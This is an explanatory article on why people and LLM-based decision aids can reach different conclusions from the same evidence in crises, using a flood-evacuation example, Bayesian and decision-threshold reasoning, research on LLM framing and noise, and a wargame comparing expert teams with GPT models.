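# When humans and AI reach different conclusions from the same evidence in a crisis

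## What it means to disagree on the same evidence

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an assessment or recommendation but leaves the formal decision to them. Some recent aids run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and responds in words. A same-information disagreement occurs when the person and the AI reach different judgements or choices from the same evidence. In a flood, a mass-casualty accident or a military stand-off, someone has to act on one of the two answers before anyone can find out which was better.

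In an invented case, it is nine in the evening in a river town of 6,000 people. The emergency manager and an LLM-based aid have the same file, which contains readings from four upstream gauges and a forecast that the river will peak before dawn at between 5.0 and 5.8 metres. The levee is 5.6 metres high. The only road out floods around midnight, so an evacuation has to start by eleven. The aid recommends evacuation. The manager, on her own judgment, would keep people at home and send crews to watch the levee.

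*Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a flood-forecasting workflow that uses LLMs and limits what they may conclude with explicit rules drawn from forecasters' know-how. Each of the five LLMs tested improved the forecasts. The median score on KGE, a standard measure of fit between forecast and actual river flow on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.723 and 0.753 with an LLM and 0.662 without one. The researchers do not intend the system to replace human forecasters.

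### Three disputes that look alike

The manager and the aid may differ about the facts. For example, the aid might estimate a 30 percent chance that water will come over the levee, while the manager estimates 10 percent. Both think it probably won't, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) extends the word "disagreement" to any difference in confidence, so they still disagree in that sense.

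They may also agree on the facts but disagree about the best action. Suppose both put the chance at 30 percent and want as few deaths as possible. The manager may still prefer to move everyone to upper floors, because she expects a night evacuation in heavy rain, on one road, to kill more people than it saves. Unlike in the first dispute, she can't suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can do this with a claim but not with an action. A doctor who spends days investigating whether to use surgery or medication has in effect chosen not to operate during that time. Likewise, if the manager is still deciding at midnight, she has in effect chosen to keep the town at home.

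Finally, they may agree on the chance of flooding and on what each plan would do, but disagree about what matters. Moving the residents of the town's nursing home would endanger a few frail people to lower the risk for thousands of others, and gauge readings can't settle how much danger a manager may impose on the few. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) opens with the questions of how far a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb, and whether that decision was morally justified. Two historians could likewise agree completely on the first question and disagree on the second.

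The last two disputes overlap, because the point at which a danger becomes large enough to act on depends both on what an action will achieve and on how much each kind of harm counts. The manager also can't tell from the recommendations alone which dispute she is in, since "evacuate" against "stay" looks the same in all three cases. To find out, she has to ask separately for the probability, the expected result of each plan, and the weight given to each harm. Two parties can also reach the same conclusion from different understandings of the situation. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) notes that early astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe and those who put the sun there made much the same predictions about where the planets would appear, although their pictures of the heavens were quite different.

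### Why identical information is the revealing case

Suppose the levee warden had phoned the manager at eight to report that his crew had just strengthened the weakest stretch, and nobody had entered the repair into the aid. The missing information would explain the disagreement, and entering it might settle the matter by changing the recommendation. Oktar and colleagues observe that giving both sides the same data is a common strategy for reducing disagreement. This strategy can't help when both sides already have the same data, because they disagree over how to judge it.

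Two competent judges can reach different conclusions from the same evidence because it may fit more than one explanation. For example, the stars look the same size all year round. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre took this as confirmation, since the stars would then always be equally far away. Supporters of the rival view also took it as confirmation, because they held that the stars were so distant that the earth's movement around the sun made no visible difference. The same kind of disagreement could arise during a flood. If one upstream gauge drops suddenly at nine, a manager may conclude that the flood is easing, while the AI aid attributes the drop to a failed embankment that is letting water across the fields.

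Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior (the probability they give to a possibility before they see the new evidence) cannot knowingly keep holding different estimates. *The Complexity of Agreement* adds that this is true even if neither knows what kind of evidence the other relied on. So when a disagreement lasts, one of the theorem's conditions was not met. The two may have started from different priors, or at least one of them may have misunderstood the evidence or weighed it by its own criteria.

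Philosophers disagree about whether reaching different conclusions from the same evidence means somebody made a mistake. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, defines uniqueness as the view that a given body of evidence allows at most one rational response, and permissiveness as the denial of that view. Under uniqueness, 10 percent and 30 percent cannot both be reasonable readings of the river file, so it makes sense to look for the error. Under permissiveness, both could be faultless, and the search might find nothing.

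Either way, the disagreement gives the manager evidence about how reliable her own reasoning is, which *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) calls higher-order evidence. The aid's answer adds no new fact about the river, but it is often a reason for her to be less confident and check her working, especially if the aid is as well placed to judge as she is. Researchers have rarely studied disagreement on the same evidence in human-AI teams. The survey *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) found that most of the work it covered traced disagreement to a difference in knowledge, although limited reasoning ability can lead a person to a different decision even when the AI has the same information.

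### How equal the information really is

A person and an AI never have exactly the same information. The manager remembers a flood from ten years ago, and the aid has whatever its training text contained. It is more useful to reserve "the same evidence" for evidence about the case at hand, and to treat background knowledge as part of what each judge brings to the case. The manager's memory of the old flood is then background, while what she saw when she walked the levee this afternoon is evidence, which the aid does not have unless she typed it in.

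Even this narrower equality is easily lost in the field. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States, 19 of whom described information getting worse as it passes from caller to dispatcher to crew. One used a dispatch system that labels both a hurt toe and an amputation "injury major". A paramedic worried that someone might leave out a vital sign or phrase a question to an AI in a misleading way. Another had wanted to launch a helicopter for a critical patient in a remote area, but a colleague who had not yet arrived, and who had the findings only through a third person, said no. An AI that works from typed notes also gets the findings secondhand.

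Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that an LLM cannot tell whether relevant context is missing. They imagine a staff officer who gives a model data about Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer's choice of which data to include shapes the answer.

The AI can also see more of the evidence than the person does, when it selects and summarises what the person reads. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) examines clinicians' views of two forms of AI support for trauma care, recommendations and a synthesis of the patient's information. The clinicians had fewer concerns about the synthesis, which one surgical resident thought should be "pretty objective". That trust is risky because a summary can omit the one reading that would have made a doctor object. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board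 China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how a similarly flawed intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026, after an analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo. Interviewed about the incident for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), former Air Force intelligence officer Jacquelyn Schneider said that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see where the data came from.

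These differences give a scale with three steps.

| Step | In the river town | What a disagreement can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | Manager and aid both have the gauge readings and the forecast, and nothing else about tonight | They judged the evidence differently |
| Same file plus the scene | The manager has also walked the levee | They judged differently, or she saw something the aid lacks |
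| AI-filtered evidence | The manager reads the aid's summary of the gauges and forecast | She doubts the summary or knows something outside it; agreement is weak confirmation |

The steps rank how much a disagreement reveals about judgement, not how useful the arrangement is. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) treats different information as one possible reason why a person and a machine might do better together than apart. It simulates this with ten pieces of information about each case, some visible to both sides and the rest split equally between them. A manager who has walked the levee is more useful to the town than one who has not, though her disagreement with the aid is harder to interpret. Even when both sides have the same file, they may not both have read it. Some of the clinicians in the study by Hou and colleagues described tunnel vision under pressure,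 fixing on the urgent task and missing other things.

### What makes a decision a crisis decision

The manager has two hours. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) calls both speed and accuracy in forecasting critical for saving lives in floods, but in the river town each hour of waiting for better gauge readings leaves people less time to get out. She can send evacuated families home in the morning, but any drownings are irreversible. Water may have reached this height at the levee only once, or never, so she and the aid have little record to learn from.

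Feedback comes late or never. By dawn she will know whether the levee held, but a levee can hold whether the risk of failure was 10 percent or 30 percent, so one night cannot show whose estimate was better. In other crises, a government that strikes first because it expects an attack may never even learn whether the attack was coming.

*Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), from the US military research agency DARPA, defines a related category, difficult decisions, as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists, with uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values adding to the difficulty. A crisis decision can fit this definition, but it does not have to. For example, whether the water will come over the levee has a right answer, but the manager cannot know it in time to decide.

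### False alarms, misses and human oversight

Her decision could be a false alarm, where she acts on a danger that isn't there, or a miss, where she fails to act on a real one. If the aid's 30 percent is accurate, the water comes over on about thirty of every hundred evenings with exactly this file. A manager who evacuates every time has about seventy false alarms and no misses, while one who never evacuates has about thirty misses and no false alarms. Nothing in the file distinguishes the evenings when the water comes over from the others, so better reasoning about the same file cannot eliminate both kinds of error.

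False alarms and misses seldom do equal harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that a train that brakes for an object mistaken for a person may lose only time, whereas a train that fails to detect a real person may kill them. But the same paper cites earlier studies in which false alarms often damaged people's trust in automation more than misses did. *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding* (2024) explains that false alarms in public warnings can also cause "warning fatigue", in which people who have heard too many alerts may ignore the one that matters.

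*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) discusses "counterfactual misses", losses that would not have occurred had people decided without the AI. Suppose a manager would have sent the sandbag crews to the west bank, but the AI sends them to the east bank and the west bank floods. The AI's allocation may still have been the best one available, but the manager will have trouble explaining that to the people who live on the west bank.

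Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, question, correct or stop an AI system's output or action. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for the person doing it. In the river town, the manager must have the power to issue or withhold the evacuation order. She must know enough about the river and the aid to see when a recommendation is dangerous. She must be able to stay focused and follow through on her decisions, and she must want to reduce the risk. If the sirens sound whatever she presses, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option,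 and she is responsible for an outcome she cannot prevent.

A manager could meet all these conditions on paper and still correct nothing if she never disagrees with the AI. If it makes a hundred yes-or-no recommendations, ten of them wrong, and she accepts them all, ten errors go through, as many as without her. If she overrides eight and is right about five of those, she removes five errors and adds three, which leaves eight. If she is right about only three of the eight, she ends with twelve errors, and the town would have been safer without her. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to doubt, makes her more likely to accept all hundred. She may still be useful without disagreeing, since Gaube and colleagues also count taking over when a system breaks down as oversight.

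*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) formally derives a general condition: a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone only if they mostly resolve their disagreements in favour of whichever side is right. The person may have few chances to correct the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorted test items by whether the human, the AI, both or neither had the right answer, and found relatively few that only the human got right. Deferring to the human repairs an AI error only on those items. A manager who wants to improve on the AI's answers has to recognise these few cases, even though they look just like the ones in which she is wrong.

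## Why the same evidence leads to different decisions

To decide from the evidence whether to give an order, a person or an AI needs a starting estimate of the danger, a view of how far each piece of evidence should change that estimate, and a sense of how probable the danger must be before acting. The two can differ on any of these. Their answers can also vary with the wording of the question and with noise, which is variation in judgements of the same case that nothing in the case explains.

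### The starting probability

Suppose a missile-warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the days without one. Today it sounds. It is tempting to put the chance of an attack at 99 percent, but that is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack. The chance of an attack if there is an alarm also depends on the prior, the probability the judge gave to an attack before the alarm sounded. Bayes' rule combines the two (the vertical bar means "given"):

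P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the probability that an alarm is real is (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999), or about 9 percent. That prior implies 100 attacks in a million days, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 days, so only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms are real. A judge whose prior is 1 in 100 expects 10,000 attacks in the same million days. She therefore expects 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones, which puts the probability at about 91 percent.

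Both judges accept the same error rates and do the arithmetic correctly. For both, the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (99 percent divided by 0.1 percent). They differ only in their prior, which is how likely they thought an attack was before the alarm, and no one can look up the right value. One officer might estimate it from every day since the system went into service, while another might use only days of open military crisis, when an attack is more likely but there are few days to count. An LLM's prior comes from its training, and nobody sets it as a number. If dramatic warnings are overrepresented in its training text, the model's prior could be too high, though it could also have learned that famous warnings turned out to be false.

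More evidence can shrink the gap. A second alarm, from a separate system with the same error rates, would raise the first judge's estimate from 9 to 99 percent and the other's from 91 to 99.99 percent. But this works only if the two systems make their errors independently, and the second alarm adds almost nothing if both rely on the same faulty satellite.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats, with GPT-4o and Claude, experiments that Cao and colleagues ran on people in 2019. In one experiment, people's final probabilities matched what Bayes' rule gives from their own priors and their own reading of the evidence, and the two LLMs behaved similarly. In another, GPT-4o treated the evidence as impossible under the alternative explanation in 99 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in 96 percent. In the missile case, that would be like assuming the system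 never gives a false alarm, which would make the answer 100 percent whatever the prior.

### The weight of each cue

The missile example supplies the error rates. In most crises nobody does, so the judge has to decide how much each piece of evidence should count. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes this step. A judge cannot see directly whether the levee will hold and has to look at the question through cues, such as gauge readings and forecasts. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, write the model as a sum:

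J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

J is the judgement, each C is a cue, and each β is the weight the judge gives to that cue. Researchers estimate the weights from a judge's past decisions. They can also estimate how well each cue predicts the outcome, to check whether the judge relies on the right cues.

In the river town, suppose the manager and the aid both start at 5 percent. The forecast range reaches above the top of the levee, which raises the danger, and one upstream gauge has suddenly dropped, which seems to lower it. The manager adds 20 points for the forecast and subtracts 15 for the gauge, which gives 10 percent. The aid adds 30 points and subtracts only 5, because a drop might also mean a failed embankment, which gives 30 percent. They agree on whether each fact raises or lowers the danger but disagree on how much.

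Weller and Barkett used the model to compare ten LLMs with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial. The judges had the whole case, while the LLMs had only a profile built from 45 yes-or-no features. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of weights as the court's and −1 means the opposite pattern, the LLMs ranged from 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini to −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano. Telling the LLMs which features had counted most in the court's past decisions raised GPT-5.4-nano's score to about 0.70, so stating the weights can reduce at least some disagreements over them.

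Models can have similar accuracy despite such differences. In a second study, five LLMs rated loan applicants, half of whom a bank had classed as good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of them and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent, yet both agreed with the bank about half the time. Matching the weights humans used in the past is not always desirable either. The bank's decisions had given weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers.

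A model can also recognise that a cue matters and then ignore it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 LLMs invented disputes in which two sources contradicted each other and one had the better track record. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better source almost perfectly. When the researchers swapped the track records, GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, while Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not change. GPT-5.4 responded little to track records but strongly to whether the reports rested on independent evidence, which hardly affected GPT-6 Sol. These two models would disagree with each other, and not only with a person, about two missile alarms that might rely on the same satellite. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show which model weighs evidence more as people do.

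In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people and three LLMs the same news comments, with the same instructions and the same labels saying who had supposedly written them. People rated the logic of comments containing a fallacy at 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and 2.40 when there was no label. The LLMs' ratings barely depended on the label. The label was irrelevant to the logic in this task, so people were wrong to give it weight. In an emergency, though, the source of a report often matters, and ignoring it could lead to worse judgments.

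The order in which evidence arrives can also affect a decision. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had LLMs decide whether to convict over three rounds of evidence. The larger models roughly tracked the Bayesian answer, but they discounted weak later evidence that contradicted a stronger early signal, much as people often do. Instructions to follow Bayes' rule did not remove these deviations. A person and an AI who receive the same reports in a different order may therefore reach different conclusions, even though both have all the reports by the time they decide.

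When humans and an AI have different information, it is hard to tell whether they disagree because they weigh the evidence differently or because one side is missing facts. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three LLMs classify 2,302 news sites as reliable or unreliable from their homepages and compared the answers with expert ratings. The models agreed with the experts on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini also called a third of the reliable ones unreliable. The experts consider things like a site's corrections policy, which its homepage may not show.

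### From a probability to a decision

Two decision-makers who agree on the probability of danger may still choose differently because they have different decision thresholds. A decision threshold is the probability of danger above which a decision-maker acts, and it follows from how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger.

Let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is an error only if the danger isn't there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Waiting is an error only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × M. The judge is indifferent when the two are equal:

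(1 − p) × F = p × M

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose the manager and the aid both put the chance of flooding at 30 percent. If the aid treats a miss as nine times worse than a false alarm, its threshold for evacuation is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent, so it recommends evacuating. If the manager counts the two errors equally, her threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 percent, so she waits. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, the expected harm under the aid's weights is 0.7 for evacuating and 2.7 for waiting. Under the manager's weights, it is 0.7 for evacuating and 0.3 for waiting. The decisions differ because of these weights, not because either has misjudged the river. The weights may reflect different predictions about the results of an evacuation or different values, which doctors may also have when they ration care.

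The formula also shows how much the missile judges' priors matter. Acting on a 9 percent chance makes sense only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, whereas acting on a 91 percent chance makes sense unless a false alarm is more than about ten times as bad as a miss. How high the chance must be also depends on the action. Waking the head of government does little harm if the alarm is false, so a 9 percent chance is more than enough. Even 91 percent may be far too low for launching missiles, because attacking a country that has not attacked could start the war the system is meant to warn about.

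Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, trace it to a treatment threshold that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980, the harm of treatment divided by the sum of its harm and benefit. They point out that any recommendation made without stated costs still implies a threshold. They asked four older open models to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes without stating any costs, so nobody had chosen how to balance missed cases against false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88 percent of the patients who went on to develop diabetes and 51 percent of those who did not. Qwen-2.5-7B flagged 98 percent and 72 percent of the same groups.

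Liu and colleagues told the models, in three different wordings, that a miss was up to 20 times as serious as a false alarm, or the reverse, but this did not reliably help. A model that used this information correctly would lean towards "high risk" as misses became more serious and towards "low risk" as false alarms did. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test, and both were larger models with the original wording.

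*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the decisions of six small LLMs matched the probabilities they stated. The researchers gave the models written cases from 20 datasets and asked for a probability. Then, in a new conversation with the same evidence, they added how bad each kind of error would be and asked for a decision. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The probabilities also moved once the consequences of errors were included, by roughly 16 to 24 points more than chance variation would explain. That shift is a mistake whatever one's values, because the number of people living behind a levee does not change how likely the river is to flood. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5 and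 8 percent in three of the models, and earlier tests had found frontier models fairly coherent. Small models still matter in a crisis, because an agency may need a model that runs on its own hardware when the network is down.

People and LLMs also differ in how much they will stake on the same odds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five LLMs and 120 students the same instructions for a standard psychological test. Players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed which colour hid a coin and bet part of their score. People bet little when the boxes were split six to four and much more when the split was nine to one. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90 percent whatever the split. That is close to the strategy with the highest expected score, and these models outscored the people.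 But the expected score doesn't reflect how bad it would be to lose nearly everything at once, which may be a good reason for a person to stake less on a six-to-four chance in an irreversible crisis.

### The wording of the question

The manager's aid could report a 30 percent chance that water comes over the levee or a 70 percent chance that it doesn't. The probability is the same, but the wording can change what a person or an AI decides. Psychologists call this a framing effect. In the best-known example, by Tversky and Kahneman, people choose between a gamble and a programme that is certain to save 200 of 600 people, which can also be described as letting 400 die. They tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

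In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested six models on scenarios of this kind. The share of safe choices was between 27 and 79 percentage points lower when the wording described losses rather than gains. The researchers then let the models read up to four of seven cards with more details about the options, such as costs and timing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so part of the improvement may only mean that the safe option looked better.

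They also gave the original scenarios and the same cards to 198 students. Among decisions made after opening no more than one card, the difference between the wordings was 19 points. This does not show that people are less sensitive to framing than LLMs, because the students always answered the questions about gains first, and those questions concerned different emergencies from the ones about losses.

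*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 LLMs with people on risky choices and found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models were insensitive to framing and close to maximising the expected payoff, while conversational models were sensitive to framing and slightly more like people. But reasoning does not seem to prevent framing effects in every setting. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice of seven LLMs on 240 high-stakes decisions in areas such as healthcare and law, stating either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. The recommendation changed in 32 percent of cases overall, and in 33 percent for GPT-5, a reasoning model. The two results may differ because a model can calculate the answer to a gamble with stated payoffs, but usually can't do so for a question such as whether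 to have an operation.

Almost all the changes in advice were to or from "uncertain", and fewer than 1 percent went from yes to no or back. These changes are less alarming than full reversals, but they could still create disagreement. A manager can make her own decision without contradicting the aid when its answer is "uncertain", but if one changed phrase turns that answer into "no", she has to override the aid to make the same decision. In a smaller test, putting every probability into a standard form before the model answered cut the changes from 34 to 7 percent, so this source of disagreement takes little effort to reduce.

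### Noise

Sometimes neither side could give a reason for the disagreement. From the same file, the manager might estimate 25 percent when she is rested and 35 percent when she is tired. If her threshold is 30 percent, she waits when rested and evacuates when tired. If it is 10 percent, she evacuates either way. Such noise therefore changes decisions mainly when the estimate is close to the threshold.

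*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) draws on older research in which people's judgements became less consistent as the number of cues grew. Even experienced people differed widely in how they weighted the same cues. LLMs often label text more consistently than people do, though their labels can also vary from run to run. In Li and colleagues' tests, the models' choices were also mostly more consistent than the students'.

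Consistent decisions can still be wrong. In one of those tests, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without notice. Most of the models got more right than the people did. But the errors of four of the five models came more often from still applying the old rule, while people's errors were more often random. An emergency can also change without notice, for example when an embankment breaks during a flood that had been following the forecast.

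This matters because averaging reduces noise but not consistent errors. If four independent estimates are each typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by 5. But an AI that starts from the wrong prior will make much the same error each time it is asked. Noise is also easier to detect in an LLM than in a manager, because the LLM can answer the same question twenty times in new conversations, while the manager remembers her earlier answers.

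### Why the agreement theorem does not force agreement

Under Aumann's 1976 theorem, two people will assign the same probability to an event if three main conditions hold. They must start from a common prior, reason by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their probabilities for the event. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

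The result is surprising because the two may have seen different evidence. If one officer has a radar reading and the other a satellite image, each can learn something about the evidence they haven't seen from the other's stated probability. If both have the same file and start from the same prior, Bayes' rule gives them the same probability without either needing to hear the other's answer.

The prior in Aumann's theorem includes both the chance of an attack and how likely each piece of evidence would be with and without one. Two officers who both put the initial chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 but disagree about the false alarm rate therefore do not have a common prior. Many disagreements about how much weight to give a cue are, in this sense, disagreements about priors.

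A person and an AI are likely to break all three conditions. The manager's prior comes from her years on the river and the aid's from its training, and neither has access to the other's. People and LLMs both depart from Bayes' rule, for example by giving too little weight to late evidence. They also usually lack common knowledge of each other's estimates, since the manager may see only the word "evacuate" and the aid doesn't have her estimate unless she types it in.

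Even if every condition were met, the theorem would apply only to beliefs. The manager and the aid could reach the same estimate of 30 percent, but with thresholds of 50 and 10 percent respectively, the manager would still wait and the aid would still recommend evacuation. Making them exchange estimates until they agreed would not resolve that difference. They could also agree on a wrong number, since a common prior can be inaccurate.

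### Do LLMs judge at all?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, would object to comparing an LLM's conclusion with a person's. They argue that an LLM has no beliefs and evaluates nothing. It generates each piece of text according to how likely it is to follow the text so far, and its apparent conclusion is only the place where the text stops. On their account, an LLM can't perceive a situation, draw on experience, care what happens or notice that it doesn't know, as people can, and it must always produce an answer. They also argue that larger models are more convincing but no more able to judge.

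Language models produce text by predicting it, and a fluent explanation is poor evidence of careful evaluation. But we can't tell what computation goes into a prediction just from knowing that a model predicts text. To continue a patient's file with the right risk category, a model might have to work out the risk.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the internal activity of their four models. They could use that activity to distinguish patients who later developed diabetes from those who did not about as well as standard statistical methods do. They could also tell whether a prompt had made misses or false alarms more serious, although some of that signal came simply from the different words in the prompts. So the models held information about both the patient's risk and how serious each error was, but in most cases did not combine the two correctly. The evidence is correlational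 and doesn't prove that the models used this information, but it fits poorly with the idea that they only produce plausible phrasing.

Behaviour can also test the claim that an LLM only produces plausible text. If that were all it did, there would be no particular reason for its answers to follow the relevant facts and ignore the irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues constructed disputes between two sources. Exchanging the sources' track records reversed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time, while changing the order of the text had almost no effect. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 44 percentage points with text order, 52 points with the timing of the events described, and less than 1 point with track records. The description "it only predicts text" is equally true of both models, so it cannot explain why track records strongly affected one model's choices and text order the other's.

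Work by Yamin and colleagues also challenges the claim that an LLM cannot withhold judgment. They left out one or both of the error costs in half of their cases, so that no decision was justified. When asked directly, the untrained models correctly identified what, if anything, was missing in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training on the task, they did so in 85 to nearly 100 percent of cases and declined to decide when a cost was missing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard an LLM's statements of uncertainty as text produced without an inner sense of doubt.

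By then the argument is partly about what "judgement" means. If judging requires caring about the outcome or answering for it, these experiments give no reason to think that LLMs judge. If it means reaching an assessment that depends on the evidence in the right way, some LLMs do it on some tasks, and people sometimes fail to, as the readers swayed by an author label did. The manager in the river town mainly needs to know whether the aid's recommendation changes when the evidence changes but not when only the wording does, and she can test that without deciding whether the aid can judge.

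### Finding the source of a disagreement

The manager and the aid can answer the same short set of questions. Questions about probabilities should come before any mention of costs, which can distort an LLM's estimates, and each question should be put to the LLM in a new conversation. To learn how much weight each cue gets, changing a fact and asking again is more reliable than asking which facts matter, since a model may name the right cue without using it.

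| Source of disagreement | Question for both | Answer that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | How likely was a flood before tonight's readings came in, and which past evenings does that figure count? | The estimates already differ before the evidence |
| Cue weights | What would the estimate be if the upstream gauge had not dropped? | The same change in the file moves one estimate much further |
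| Decision threshold | How many needless evacuations would be as bad as one missed flood? | The probabilities are close, but one side says nine and the other says one |
| Framing | Is the decision the same if the question gives the chance that the levee holds? | One side changes its answer although the probability is the same |
| Noise | Is the answer the same on another occasion, or in a new conversation, with the same file? | One side's answers vary as much as the two sides differ |

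## Comparisons in simulated military and nuclear crises

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, and nobody can rerun a real crisis with a person and then an AI in charge, so researchers use wargames. Players act as decision-makers, read a briefing about an invented crisis and choose what to do, and the organisers then tell them what happened next. An LLM can read the same briefing and choose from the same options, so wargames should be a good way to find out where humans and AI disagree when given the same information, but most of the AI wargames that have made headlines had no human players.

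### 214 experts and three language models

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made the fullest comparison with human players. They divided 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team played senior US officials advising the president during a crisis set in 2026. In the scenario, a US aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait, Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to them, and militia members have fired on a US helicopter.

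The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended when the US ships could fire and how far to rely on a new AI weapon system, which could pick targets and, if allowed, shoot at them. In the second, the president had switched the system on regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese crew members. The team then chose how to respond, with options from diplomacy to invasion. The two moves offered 21 actions in all, and a team could pick several. Between games, the researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to exploit the incident or return to normal.

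GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three OpenAI models that are now several generations old, received the scenario and options as text, while the human players saw the same briefing as slides. The humans and the models had nearly the same information but different tasks. The researchers asked people what they would recommend, but asked each LLM to simulate, as accurately as possible, a team of humans with backgrounds like those of the real players. The LLM's answer was therefore a prediction of what experts would do, and it might have recommended something different as an adviser. The river-town manager needs to know what her aid would advise, which this experiment measures only indirectly.

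The researchers ran 80 simulated games with each model and compared how often the humans and the model chose each action.

| Model | Actions with no significant difference from the human teams, out of 21 | Actions the model chose more often than the human teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | Hold fire unless fired upon; increase defence production; call up reserves or start a draft |
| GPT-4 | 10 | Hold fire unless fired upon; let the AI weapon pick targets while a human fires; increase defence production; gather intelligence at home |
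| GPT-4o | 9 | Hold fire unless fired upon; let the AI weapon pick targets while a human fires; increase defence production; clandestine or special operations |

A match in this table means that human and simulated teams chose an action at similar rates, which is weaker than agreement. If half the human teams and half the simulated teams chose cyber operations, the rates would match perfectly, but a human team and a simulated team paired at random would differ on that action half the time. With only 48 human teams, the experiment could also miss moderate differences.

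The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it ordered the ships to fire on nearby Chinese vessels in about 23 more games per 100 than GPT-4 or GPT-4o. One such order could matter more than several mismatches over intelligence gathering.

All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless attacked, but also more inclined to prepare the country for a longer conflict. The human teams were somewhat more likely to stay restrained. After choosing de-escalatory actions in the first move, they acted aggressively in the second 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and about 85 percent for the other two models.

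In other respects, the human teams and all three models reacted alike. China's attitude changed their choices, but the weapon's accuracy had no measurable effect on any of them, whether it assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time or 95 to 99 percent. This agreement is not reassuring, because a weapon that misjudges up to three in ten threats seems to need different rules from one that is nearly always right.

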